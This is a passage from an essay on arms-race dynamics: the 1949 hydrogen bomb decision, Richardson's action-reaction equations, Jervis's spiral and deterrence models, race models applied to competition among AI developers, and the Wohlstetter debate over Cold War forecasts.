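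York thought that even the worst case would have left the strategic balance intact. Going from a successful prototype to a large number of weapons usually takes several years, and he thought the Americans had the greater capacity to produce them. In the meantime they would have had a large stock of fission bombs, including the 500-kiloton version for the few targets that needed it. He concluded that people who expected disaster from following the committee's advice were "almost surely wrong".

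In York's best case, nobody would have pursued the Super directly, and the key ideas might not have appeared until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. He thought both leaders were more serious about limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been, and might have managed to prevent the weapon. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk.

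### Problems with York's dates

York makes different assumptions about invention in his two estimates. He thinks Soviet scientists would have needed years longer to find the two-stage design without an American example, but that American scientists would have found it on schedule after seeing a Soviet bomb that did not use it. The Americans did invent it first, without an example. But Goncharov's *Milestones* traces the invention partly to the preparations for George, a test that York himself describes as a response to the Soviet atomic bomb. If the United States had abandoned the Super in 1950, it would probably have cancelled George too, so it is unclear how quickly American scientists would have found the design once a new programme began.

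An American Mike in 1955 or 1956 would also have been an experiment too heavy to drop, while the real Soviet bomb of November 1955 was dropped from an aircraft. The United States took 16 months to get from Mike to Bravo, a design that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft. The same interval after a Mike test in April 1956 would have put the equivalent of Bravo in August 1957, and the Soviet Union would have had a deliverable two-stage design for nearly two years before the United States did. The Americans might have saved time by skipping the liquid-fuelled device, but they would have needed a plant to make the lithium fuel. York would have to answer that a few Soviet prototypes matter little against a far larger number of American fission bombs.

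Holloway provides some support for this. His figures suggest that the Soviet stockpile was perhaps a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s. He also describes a study at Sarov, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, which concluded that the roughly 1,000 American fission bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union, while the thermonuclear arsenal of 1957 could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. So giving up the Super would have left the United States with much less destructive power. But York needed only to show that the remaining bombs would deter an attack, which takes much less than winning a war.

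Another difficulty is that the Soviet Union had a way to make a megaton bomb without the two-stage idea. Wellerstein and Geist report that by August 1955 the Soviet Union had a larger layer cake ready for testing, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. Soviet leaders did not test it because the two-stage bomb was almost ready. In York's "most probable" version they would have had no two-stage bomb to wait for, so they would presumably have tested the layer cake. The Soviet Union would then have had a bomb of more than a megaton in 1955, not 1957 or 1958.

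This would have embarrassed the United States but probably not endangered it. The large layer cake used about four times as much nuclear explosive as the two-stage bomb, so the Soviet Union could not have built many layer cakes. By the two-thirds rule that DuBridge used in 1949, a 1.8-megaton bomb would destroy a little over twice the area that King would.

### Would Stalin have held back?

Sakharov was sure that American restraint would not have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have seen such restraint, whether temporary or permanent, as either a clever feint or stupidity. In either case, he thought, they would have acted to "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity".

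Sakharov's opinion deserves weight because he worked on the bomb from 1948 and knew many of the people who ran the programme. Describing his motives in an autobiographical account in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that in 1948, well before Truman had decided anything, he had no doubt that a Soviet superweapon was vital to his country and to the world balance of power. However, he was a young physicist and had no part in Stalin's decisions. His view that Soviet leaders would have seized the opportunity at once is also somewhat at odds with the record of 1949, when Beria took months to act on the scientists' recommendation.

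Holloway's evidence also suggests that Stalin is unlikely to have given up a promising weapon because the United States had held back. Stalin did not expect war soon after 1945, but he expected one in 20 or 30 years, and he invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet aircraft as well as in the atomic bomb. He also believed that showing weakness would encourage the Americans to go on intimidating him.

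In his best-known counterfactual, quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Holloway concludes that Stalin would still have wanted an atomic bomb if Truman had kept him better informed, because the danger he saw was "the American monopoly of the bomb". This reasoning doesn't apply directly to the hydrogen bomb, because if the United States had given it up, Stalin would have had no monopoly to break. But the United States would still have had many more fission bombs than the Soviet Union, and a Soviet hydrogen bomb could have helped to make up for that. I therefore expect that Stalin would have gone ahead, but perhaps with less urgency than in February 1950, when Beria could tell him that the enemy was about to have the weapon.

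Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the layer cake test. His successors approved the work on the two-stage bomb. Holloway reports that Khrushchev could not sleep after his first full briefing on nuclear weapons that autumn, which gives York's best case a little support. But the Soviet Union still tested the two-stage bomb in November 1955.

Three claims are at stake here, and the evidence for them is uneven:

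- **Stalin would have gone ahead anyway.** Sakharov and Holloway make this likely, and no evidence suggests that he would have matched American restraint.
- **He would have gone at the same speed.** This is doubtful. His government gave its order only after Truman's announcement, and Soviet scientists found the two-stage design only after Bravo.
- **Restraint would have cost the United States little.** This is York's claim, and it depends on American stockpiles, factories and the speed of an American response.

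Stalin goes ahead with the hydrogen bomb in both of York's scenarios, so Sakharov's judgement, even if entirely correct, does not refute York's case. The case does not require a slower Soviet programme either, because in York's worst scenario the Soviet Union finishes on the date it actually did. To refute York, a critic would have to show that the Americans would have taken much longer to catch up than he thought, or that their fission bombs would not have deterred an attack in the meantime.

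The Soviet record mostly supports Premise 2, which denies the second claim, though the likely delay ranges from a few months to several years. The length of the delay matters because low risk alone is not a reason to hold back. If the Soviet Union had finished at the same time whatever Truman did, restraint would have been safe, but its only benefit would have been a clearer conscience. If it had finished two or three years later, the delay would have left time to negotiate.

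### Bundy's missed chance

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the United States had missed an opportunity, but that Truman was right to build the hydrogen bomb if the alternative was to renounce it alone. He found York persuasive on the technical question but not on the political one, because he thought a president who gave up the Super and then faced what looked like a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage.

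But Bundy thought there had been a third option that nobody presented to Truman. The United States could have proposed that neither country conduct a thermonuclear test large enough for the other to detect in the atmosphere. Both could have continued theoretical work. Because a test was both necessary and detectable, as the advisers had argued, the agreement would not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil. Bundy took the idea from Fermi and Rabi's minority annex. Neither man pressed it, and Bundy found no sign that Acheson ever studied it. Bundy stressed that it could work only before the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, made a similar appeal to Acheson in 1952, but by then the preparations for Mike had too much momentum.

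Bundy wrote that there was no evidence of Soviet hesitation, and he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. The later documents strengthen his case slightly, because they show that Soviet leaders had not yet committed to the weapon when Truman was deciding. An American offer in the autumn of 1949 would have reached them before they ordered a programme.

The United States could have checked compliance with a ban more easily than the Soviet Union could. In September 1953 a panel including Bethe and Fermi worked out from the fallout that the layer cake had involved a substantial thermonuclear reaction. Soviet officials could not tell whether Mike had been thermonuclear. By the time of Bravo they had aircraft collecting radioactive debris, but in 1950 Stalin, who was not known for trusting American promises, would have had to take American compliance largely on trust.

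### The Soviet test and the American programme

The United States had also been reacting to the Soviet Union, whose 1949 atomic test made the Super urgent. Less than two weeks after Truman announced the test, Lewis Strauss wrote to his fellow commissioners that the time had come "for a quantum jump". Los Alamos proposed a six-day working week and a larger staff.

The test came earlier than Americans expected, but Soviet leaders saw it as overdue. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Kurchatov had originally aimed for 1947. Stalin had wanted the bomb to end the American monopoly and make his country safer, but according to Carnegie Quarterly, the test alarmed Americans before the Soviet Union had a significant number of atomic weapons.

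## Models in which each side arms in response to the other

Truman decided to build a hydrogen bomb under the pressure of a Soviet atomic test, and Stalin's government ordered its own after Truman announced his decision. Theorists of arms races model such exchanges to work out when each side's arming leads the other to arm further, and whether one side could calm the race by holding back. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began the best-known model while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He published his equations in 1919, but they reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares them to the supply and demand curves of economics, because most later writers on arms races have started from them.

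### Richardson's equations

Richardson described two countries, A and B, with levels of arms x and y. Each equation gives the rate at which one country's arms change over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The more B has, the faster A arms, and the same holds in reverse.
- a and b measure "fatigue", the drag that a country's own arms put on further growth because they exhaust it.
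- g and h are "grievances", constant amounts that each country adds whatever the other has.

The two countries reach a balance when neither is changing its arms, so that both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving for that point gives:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The countries settle at these levels if ab is greater than kl. If B adds one unit of arms, A eventually adds k/a units in reply, and B answers each of those with l/b units, so B's original unit leads it to add kl/ab more. If that fraction is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the additions shrink toward zero, but if it is above one, each round is larger and both arsenals grow exponentially. Richardson thought that such growth could lead to war, although Smith notes that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

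Suppose that k = l = 0.4, a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10, with time in years. Then ab (0.25) is greater than kl (0.16), and both countries settle at 100. Suppose A then halves its grievance, g, from 10 to 5. If B's arms stayed at 100, A's would fall only to 90. But B cuts its arms in response, which leads A to cut further. A ends up at about 72 and B at about 78.

The result depends heavily on l, the strength of B's reaction. The table keeps every other number the same.

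| l | Arms of A and B when g = 10 | Arms of A and B when g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 and 20 | 26 and 20 |
| 0.2 | 53 and 41 | 38 and 35 |
| 0.4 | 100 and 100 | 72 and 78 |
| 0.5 | 180 and 200 | 130 and 150 |

When l is zero, B stays at 20 whatever A does, so A saves some money by holding back but does not change the threat it faces. The dispute over restraint is therefore largely about the size of l. Oppenheimer, who thought the Soviet atomic effort "quite imitative", was in effect claiming that l was large. The Joint Chiefs, who expected the weapon to appear elsewhere whatever Americans decided, were in effect claiming that it was close to zero. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised President Kennedy, thought both k and l were small. Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, quotes his 1961 remark that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself".

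The equations also show that restraint has to last. In the example where both countries stand at 100, if A scraps half its arms once but keeps the same fears and grievances, B's arms fall to about 83 within three years and then start to rise again. After ten years both countries are back above 90, and eventually they return to 100. A single cut can do more if the system has several possible resting points. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, whose work Smith discusses, argued that some new military technologies create several resting points because each further investment in them brings a larger return than the one before. Arms control might then move both countries from a high level to a low one, where they would stay.

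Adding countries can make a stable system unstable. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 0.5 and reacts to every rival with a strength of 0.3. Two such countries reach stable levels of arms, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. With three, each reacts to its two rivals with a combined strength of 0.6, so all three arm without limit.

Richardson never specified what x and y stood for. They could be warships, military budgets or even feelings of hostility. Smith regards this vagueness as a strength because it lets people apply the equations almost anywhere, and a weakness because it makes it hard to say what evidence would refute them. Britain's policy before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined looks very much like a reaction term. But exponential growth in two countries' military spending, which Richardson took as support for his model, could also come from pressures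 inside each country, even if k and l were both zero.

### Spirals and failures to deter

Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The political scientist Robert Jervis was interested in leaders who do think but cannot be sure what the other side wants. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the fact that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. A householder who puts bars on the windows threatens nobody, but Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any such navy could also cut off German trade.

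Jervis compares two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes cooperation best and abandons it only from fear that someone else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to cheat while the other cooperates, so if they play only once, both cheat. Two countries in a Stag Hunt need only convince each other that they will hold back, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma they also need a reason not to cheat, such as repeated dealings in which a country that cheats would lose the other's cooperation later.

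People who favour arming sometimes leave mutual restraint out of the comparison. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the case in which neither built. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs also left out mutual restraint in 1949.

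How much a country can risk on cooperation depends on what it would lose if the other side cheated. A country that could survive that loss can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis's example is the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two camps disagreed about how much a Soviet lead would endanger the United States.

None of this shows how the other side will respond to restraint. Jervis set out two opposite accounts in the 1970s, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, summarises. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another, believing this will make it behave better. The other becomes frightened or angry and grows more hostile, the first state concludes that it was too mild, and two countries with minor differences end up close to war. In the deterrence model, a state makes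 concessions, believing they will satisfy the other. The other takes them as a sign of weakness and asks for more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other does not believe it and goes too far.

Restraint has opposite effects in the two models because the rival arms for different reasons. A frightened rival arms because of what the first country has, so it has less reason to arm if the first country has less. An ambitious rival wants to gain something and is held back mainly by the strength of the opposition, so weaker opposition makes its aims easier to achieve. In Richardson's terms, l is positive for the frightened rival and can be negative for the ambitious one. If l is −0.2 and the other numbers in the example stay the same, A and B start at about 27 and 9. When A halves its grievance, A falls to about 20 and B rises to about 12. Sakharov expected Soviet leaders to take immediate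 advantage of American restraint, which corresponds to an l of zero or below.

States have made both mistakes. Jervis thinks France may have brought on a needless spiral in the 1920s by keeping a large army and reacting quickly to German assertiveness. In the 1930s, British leaders believed that misplaced hostility had caused the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a contented Germany, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe".

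The choice between firmness and conciliation doesn't always matter. According to the MIT handout, sometimes either will work and sometimes neither will. Leaders face a dilemma only when one approach would improve matters and the other would make them worse.

### How a country can tell which it faces

The MIT handout suggests several questions to ask about a rival. Does it want more than it admits, and does it see itself as an aggressor? Are its demands legitimate, and does it believe they are? Is it strong enough to think that its threats won a concession? Would the concession strengthen it enough to take later what it cannot take now? Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will assume that others know too and read any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely believes itself innocent.

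These questions are mostly about what the other side believes, which outsiders can rarely observe, but weapons are easier to see. Jervis argues that if defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, a country that only wants to keep what it has can show this by buying defensive weapons, and other countries get a warning when someone starts buying offensive ones. Building a hydrogen bomb gave no such signal, because a country that wanted it only to deter an attack would build the same bomb as one that wanted it for blackmail. Much of AI has the same problem, since a model that can find flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them.

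Even when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, a state's choice between them may not reveal much about its motives. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that if defence has the advantage, every state will buy defensive weapons, so buying them does not show good intentions and only large concessions can. In his view, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

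Fear of loss and hope of gain can produce the same hostile acts, as Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* If behaviour alone showed which motive was at work, he adds, states would know when they were in a security dilemma and would try to deal with it. Even historians who can read the archives still disagree. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba can look like ambition or fear, depending on how far back one traces his motives. He did it partly to increase pressure on the Western position in Berlin, but he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany.

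Leaders also tend to assume that others can see their good intentions. In 1949 Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty, and he quoted the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to show that a country that believes its rival knows it to be peaceful will treat every objection from the rival as proof of bad intentions, and so will always find evidence for the deterrence model.

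A state driven by fear may still be impossible to reassure, and neither model fits that case well. Jervis thinks Stalin was an example, because Stalin regarded capitalist countries as inevitably hostile and needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Jervis finds it hard to imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded the Soviet Union to forgo nuclear weapons. Restraint therefore works only if the rival is both frightened and able to believe the other side's reassurances. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes spirals that come from the security dilemma, in which a state takes its measures deliberately and knowingly, so clearing up a misunderstanding would not be enough to stop them.

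Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of smaller ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. This limits the loss if a rival cheats and gives the rival a reason not to cheat. But a patient rival could cooperate on the small steps and cheat on the one that mattered. The method also works badly if a single step can decide the contest, as many people in 1949 thought the Super would.

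### Races to invent something

Richardson's equations suit countries that add steadily to a stock of ships or missiles. The decision about the Super was whether to develop a weapon that did not yet exist, when nobody knew if it would work. AI developers also compete mainly to reach new capabilities before their rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They analyze how much care competing teams will take when the first to build a transformative AI wins everything.

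The model has n teams. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that affects everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

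The amount of safety that teams choose depends on what they know (no team can go above 1):

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ / (ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the next team.

The last formula follows from the choice facing the team in second place. It can overtake the leader by choosing slightly less safety than s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better when es is greater than Δ, so the leader cannot choose a safety level above Δ/e without being overtaken.

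When two completely hostile teams compete, with e and μ both equal to 1, and neither knows anything about capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If each knows its own capability, the average chance rises to 67 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent when they know nothing about capabilities and 83 per cent when each knows its own. If two teams know nothing about capabilities and e falls from 1 to 0.5, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams and more enmity can raise the risk, and were surprised to find that more information can too.

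When competitors know each other's capabilities, closely matched rivals are the most dangerous. If enmity, e, is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent, because almost any precaution would make it lose the race. Frontier AI resembles this case more than the others, since developers publish test scores and independent firms compare them. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to each other than American companies are to Chinese ones, which would make the contest between those two more dangerous. But a government may dislike a foreign victory much more than a company dislikes losing customers, and higher enmity raises the risk just as a smaller lead does.

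The model also makes precise Amodei's worry that American companies might slow down by more than their lead. Suppose that enmity, e, is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3. The world would still be safer than if the leader had chosen 0.2, as it otherwise would. But the leader would lose the race, and with enmity this high it would gain nothing from its caution.

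Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model leaves out several things that matter for the action-reaction argument. Chance fixes each team's capability, so a team can respond to a rival only by cutting safety, not by spending more or hiring better people. No team can decline to race. The race also ends when the first team finishes, and nothing the losers do after that matters, whereas in AI so far, followers have reached the same capability some months later and the competition has continued.

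Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) built a model of a technology race between rival powers that is closer to the situation of governments. According to Hatz, it combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which states weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of being first. They too find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. They also find that investing in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

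Safety research can increase the risk of an accident. Suppose that a government would gain 20 from deploying an immature system if nothing went wrong, and lose 100 if there were an accident. With a 25 per cent chance of an accident, it would lose 10 on average by deploying, so it waits. Safety researchers then halve the chance to 12.5 per cent. The government would now gain 5 on average, so it deploys, and the risk of an accident rises from zero to 12.5 per cent.

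Safety work does not always backfire in this way. A government that would have deployed the system at a 25 per cent risk anyway is safer at 12.5 per cent. The harm comes when safety work leads a government to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, and a close race makes this more likely by raising the reward for deploying early. The government in the example also counts only its own losses, so if an accident would harm other countries too, it may deploy when the world would be better off if it waited.

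### A follower that copies

None of these models includes a follower that copies the leader. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, copying would shrink the lead that lets the leading team take precautions. If the second team could copy half of a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster with e at 1 would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. In Richardson's model, A's arming leads B to arm more only because B reacts to it. Gan's equation does include copying, but its follower never reacts to the leader.

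The two fit together if x and y stand for capability instead of numbers of weapons. While A is ahead, B's equation becomes:

dy/dt = lx − by + h + δ(x − y)

Here δ, as in Gan's equation, is the share of the gap that copying closes. If B does not react to A at all, so that l is zero, but δ is 0.2 and the other numbers are as before, A and B settle at about 41 and 26. If A then halves its grievance, they settle at about 28 and 22. B ends up lower because it has less to copy, even though it ignores A's intentions. So a leader's restraint can slow a rival that ignores its intentions, and someone who saw only the two levels rising and falling together could not tell whether B was reacting or copying.

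## Whether the superpowers responded to each other

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the best-known statement of the action-reaction argument in a September 1967 speech to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, reprints the speech's main passages. McNamara said that a nuclear build-up on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever either side intended. He thought "realistically potential actions" would do the same, so a country could react to something its rival had not done and might never do.

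McNamara was thinking mainly of anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads and so look harmless. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that if the United States built a heavy nationwide defence, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He had already explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June, where the National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

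The argument depends on how military planners deal with uncertainty. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, McNamara (1967) said that they had to assume "a worst plausible case". The United States needed to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society, and he calculated that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Suppose American planners cannot tell whether Soviet defences will stop 10 per cent of incoming warheads or 80 per cent. To get 400 through, they need about 440 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. If they prepare for the worst and the defences turn out to be poor, the Soviet Union faces over four times as many warheads as the Americans needed, and its own planners then have to assume the worst about them.

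By McNamara's own figures, the United States already had enough weapons for the worse of these two cases. Its alert forces alone carried more than 2,200, so more than 440 would have got through even if the defences stopped 80 per cent of them. He had helped to create this surplus by advising Kennedy in 1962 to work out what American strategic forces required, then "double it and buy it".

George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued publicly against new weapons two years after McNamara's speech. In *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, Rathjens (1969) warned that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. According to Krepon, he believed the race would not slow unless each side became less uncertain about the other. Time's *The ABM* reports that he was particularly worried about countries deploying missile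 defences and multiple warheads together. A country with both might destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and then need to shoot down only the few that survived.

### From an expected defence to extra warheads

The multiple warheads that worried Rathjens are the standard example of action and reaction. The technology, known as MIRV, lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States began deploying it in the early 1970s on the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon.

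The sequence began when the Soviet Union tested Griffon, a system it designed in the early 1960s to shoot down both aircraft and missile warheads, and showed the tests on television. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, described the sequence in a comment that *Foreign Policy* printed in 1974 after Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*. He recalled that American analysts once expected about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

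American planners acted on the forecast. In 1967 McNamara told Congress that the United States had to plan "on the assumption" that Soviet cities would have some kind of missile defence by the early 1970s. Morton Halperin, who had worked for him at the Pentagon, and the arms control advocate Jeremy Stone wrote in Foreign Policy that this was at least the rationale for approving multiple warheads. A defence that can stop one warhead per missile may fail against several. Roswell Gilpatric, once McNamara's deputy, wrote that beyond a certain level of defence, the cost advantage lies increasingly with offence.

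Nitze thought that the Soviet Union then gave up on Griffon-type missile defence because it would not work against the new American warheads. The Soviet Union also developed multiple warheads of its own, which it was testing by 1974. According to Halperin and Stone, the United States had justified its own missile defence, Safeguard, by predicting that Soviet multiple warheads could arrive as early as mid-1971. The United States had also built more warheads because it expected Soviet defences, and it overestimated how soon both the defences and the Soviet multiple warheads would appear.

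The early part of this sequence is well supported, because McNamara stated his assumption before the warheads were in service, though Nitze called the expected defence only "one of the reasons" for the decision. By about 1969 almost all American analysts had concluded that the Tallinn system, a Soviet network that some had feared was a missile defence, could not stop missiles. The United States still deployed multiple warheads, and continued to do so after the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences. If defences had been the only reason for the warheads, their absence should have ended the programme. The dates are consistent with the last part of the sequence, in which the Soviet Union responded to American warheads with its own, but none of these writers cited a Soviet document to show why Moscow acted.

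### Wohlstetter's test

Wohlstetter was a strategist who had made his name at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He thought writers like Rathjens had taken for granted that the United States regularly overestimated future Soviet forces and then built too much. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, published in Foreign Policy in 1974, he checked the US forecasts.

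He collected 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the annual statements in which defence secretaries justified their budgets to Congress. The predictions were made between 1962 and 1971, and he compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. He left out short-term estimates that mostly counted launchers already under construction. He preferred the budget statements to intelligence reports because they were precise and because they were the most likely place to find exaggeration. The secretary used them to defend his programmes, and their high estimates were supposed to be higher than any from the intelligence agencies.

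Most forecasts gave a range. The table shows how many low, middle and high figures turned out to be above the real number.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Low figure too high | Middle figure too high | High figure too high | Average middle forecast as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
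| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 0 | 2 | 9 | |

The percentages understate the errors, because each forecast included missiles the Americans could already see. Wohlstetter compared only the expected and actual growth, and found that the number of intercontinental missiles had grown about three times as much as the middle forecast, and submarine missiles about twice as much. He thought officials had overcorrected after the "missile gap", the false belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. They also assumed that Soviet leaders, like many Americans, would be satisfied once they could destroy a few cities.

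In his second article, Wohlstetter looked at what the United States had built and spent. In 1974 dollars, its strategic budget was above $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961, then fell by about 8 per cent a year from 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974. The arsenal's total explosive power peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. The area it could destroy, calculated with the two-thirds rule DuBridge had used in 1949, fell by almost half after 1960. Over the same period, Soviet strategic spending rose roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter concluded that the two countries were competing, but that "race" was the wrong word for "parties moving in quite different directions".

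Wohlstetter also argued that exaggerating a threat need not lead to a build-up. McNamara decided against a heavy missile defence because the Soviet Union could add enough missiles to defeat it, so expecting more Soviet weapons led him to build less. By contrast, in the 1950s the United States spent heavily on air defence partly because it underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make that defence obsolete. A country may also build more because it expects its rival to do nothing, and Wohlstetter suggested that this might partly explain why the Soviet Union went past the American number of missiles. Whether a government responds depends on what else it could do with the money. He wrote that the "iron law" of action and reaction was made "of plastic". If "reaction" also covers doing less or doing nothing, it explains nothing, because every possible response counts.

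### What the replies established

Halperin and Stone accused Wohlstetter of attacking a claim that nobody had made. He gave only one quotation for the view that Americans "invariably" overestimated Soviet forces. It had no source, did not mention estimates, and closely resembled a sentence by Herbert York that did not contain "invariably". In their view, specialists already knew that American errors followed a pattern. The United States was slow to believe that Soviet scientists could invent something new, too quick to assume that Soviet factories could then mass-produce it, and later surprised by how long production continued.

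They also objected that Wohlstetter had counted launchers but left out the forecasts that mattered most for American decisions. The government had overestimated Soviet missile defences, multiple warheads and missile accuracy, as well as China's missile programme, and had used these forecasts to justify new weapons. This objection is strong because Wohlstetter's sample contains no forecasts of Soviet missile defence. His count refutes the claim that the United States always exaggerated, but it can't rule out that exaggeration influenced a decision about multiple warheads.

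The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", defended planning for the worst. Before reconnaissance satellites settled the question, American intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 150 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when the American strategic force presented only about 50 targets. By October 1960 most analysts no longer expected this, but about 30 per cent still did. Alsop compared preparing for it to buying fire insurance, because even an unlikely threat was worth paying to guard against if being wrong could destroy the country. His reasoning may be sound for one country, but if both countries follow it, each pays to guard against an unlikely threat from the other.

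Paul C. Warnke, another former Pentagon official, replied in 1975 with the article "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson, Paul S. Warnke (2019), explains in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* that the elder Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures but thought seeking an advantage in nuclear weapons was pointless. He described the superpowers as "jogging in tandem on a treadmill to nowhere", each copying the other's missile defences and multiple warheads, and proposed that the United States try restraint and see whether the Soviet Union responded.

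Their disagreement about whether the United States was building up or cutting back was partly about what to count. In letters in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, pointed out that the total number of American strategic warheads had fallen. The younger Warnke replied that the United States was far ahead in warheads on ballistic missiles. Both can be right, because Wohlstetter's total included thousands of air-defense warheads, which the United States was scrapping. Wohlstetter's figures show that the number of offensive strategic warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, while their average power fell by more than three-quarters. His series also ended in 1972, when the United States had only begun to install multiple warheads.

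Three other gaps limit what his data can show:

- Falling budgets do not rule out a reaction. American spending could have fallen by 8 per cent a year and still have been higher than it would have been without the Soviet Union.
- The budget series begins in 1956, after the build-up of the early 1950s, so it cannot show what caused that build-up. It mostly follows a large force of bombers as the Americans retired them and replaced them with missiles.
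- Neither the forecasts nor the budgets reveal why the Soviet Union built so many missiles. It had about 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964–65, while the United States was building towards 1,000. If Soviet leaders were reacting to this with a delay of a few years, Soviet numbers would have gone on rising after American numbers levelled off, which is what happened.

The military historian Michael Howard wrote that Wohlstetter "tore to pieces" the idea that Soviet weapons policy was simply a response to a perceived American threat (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). If Howard meant these two articles, he gave them too much credit, since nearly all of their evidence was about American forecasts and forces.

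### Politics, bureaucracy and technology

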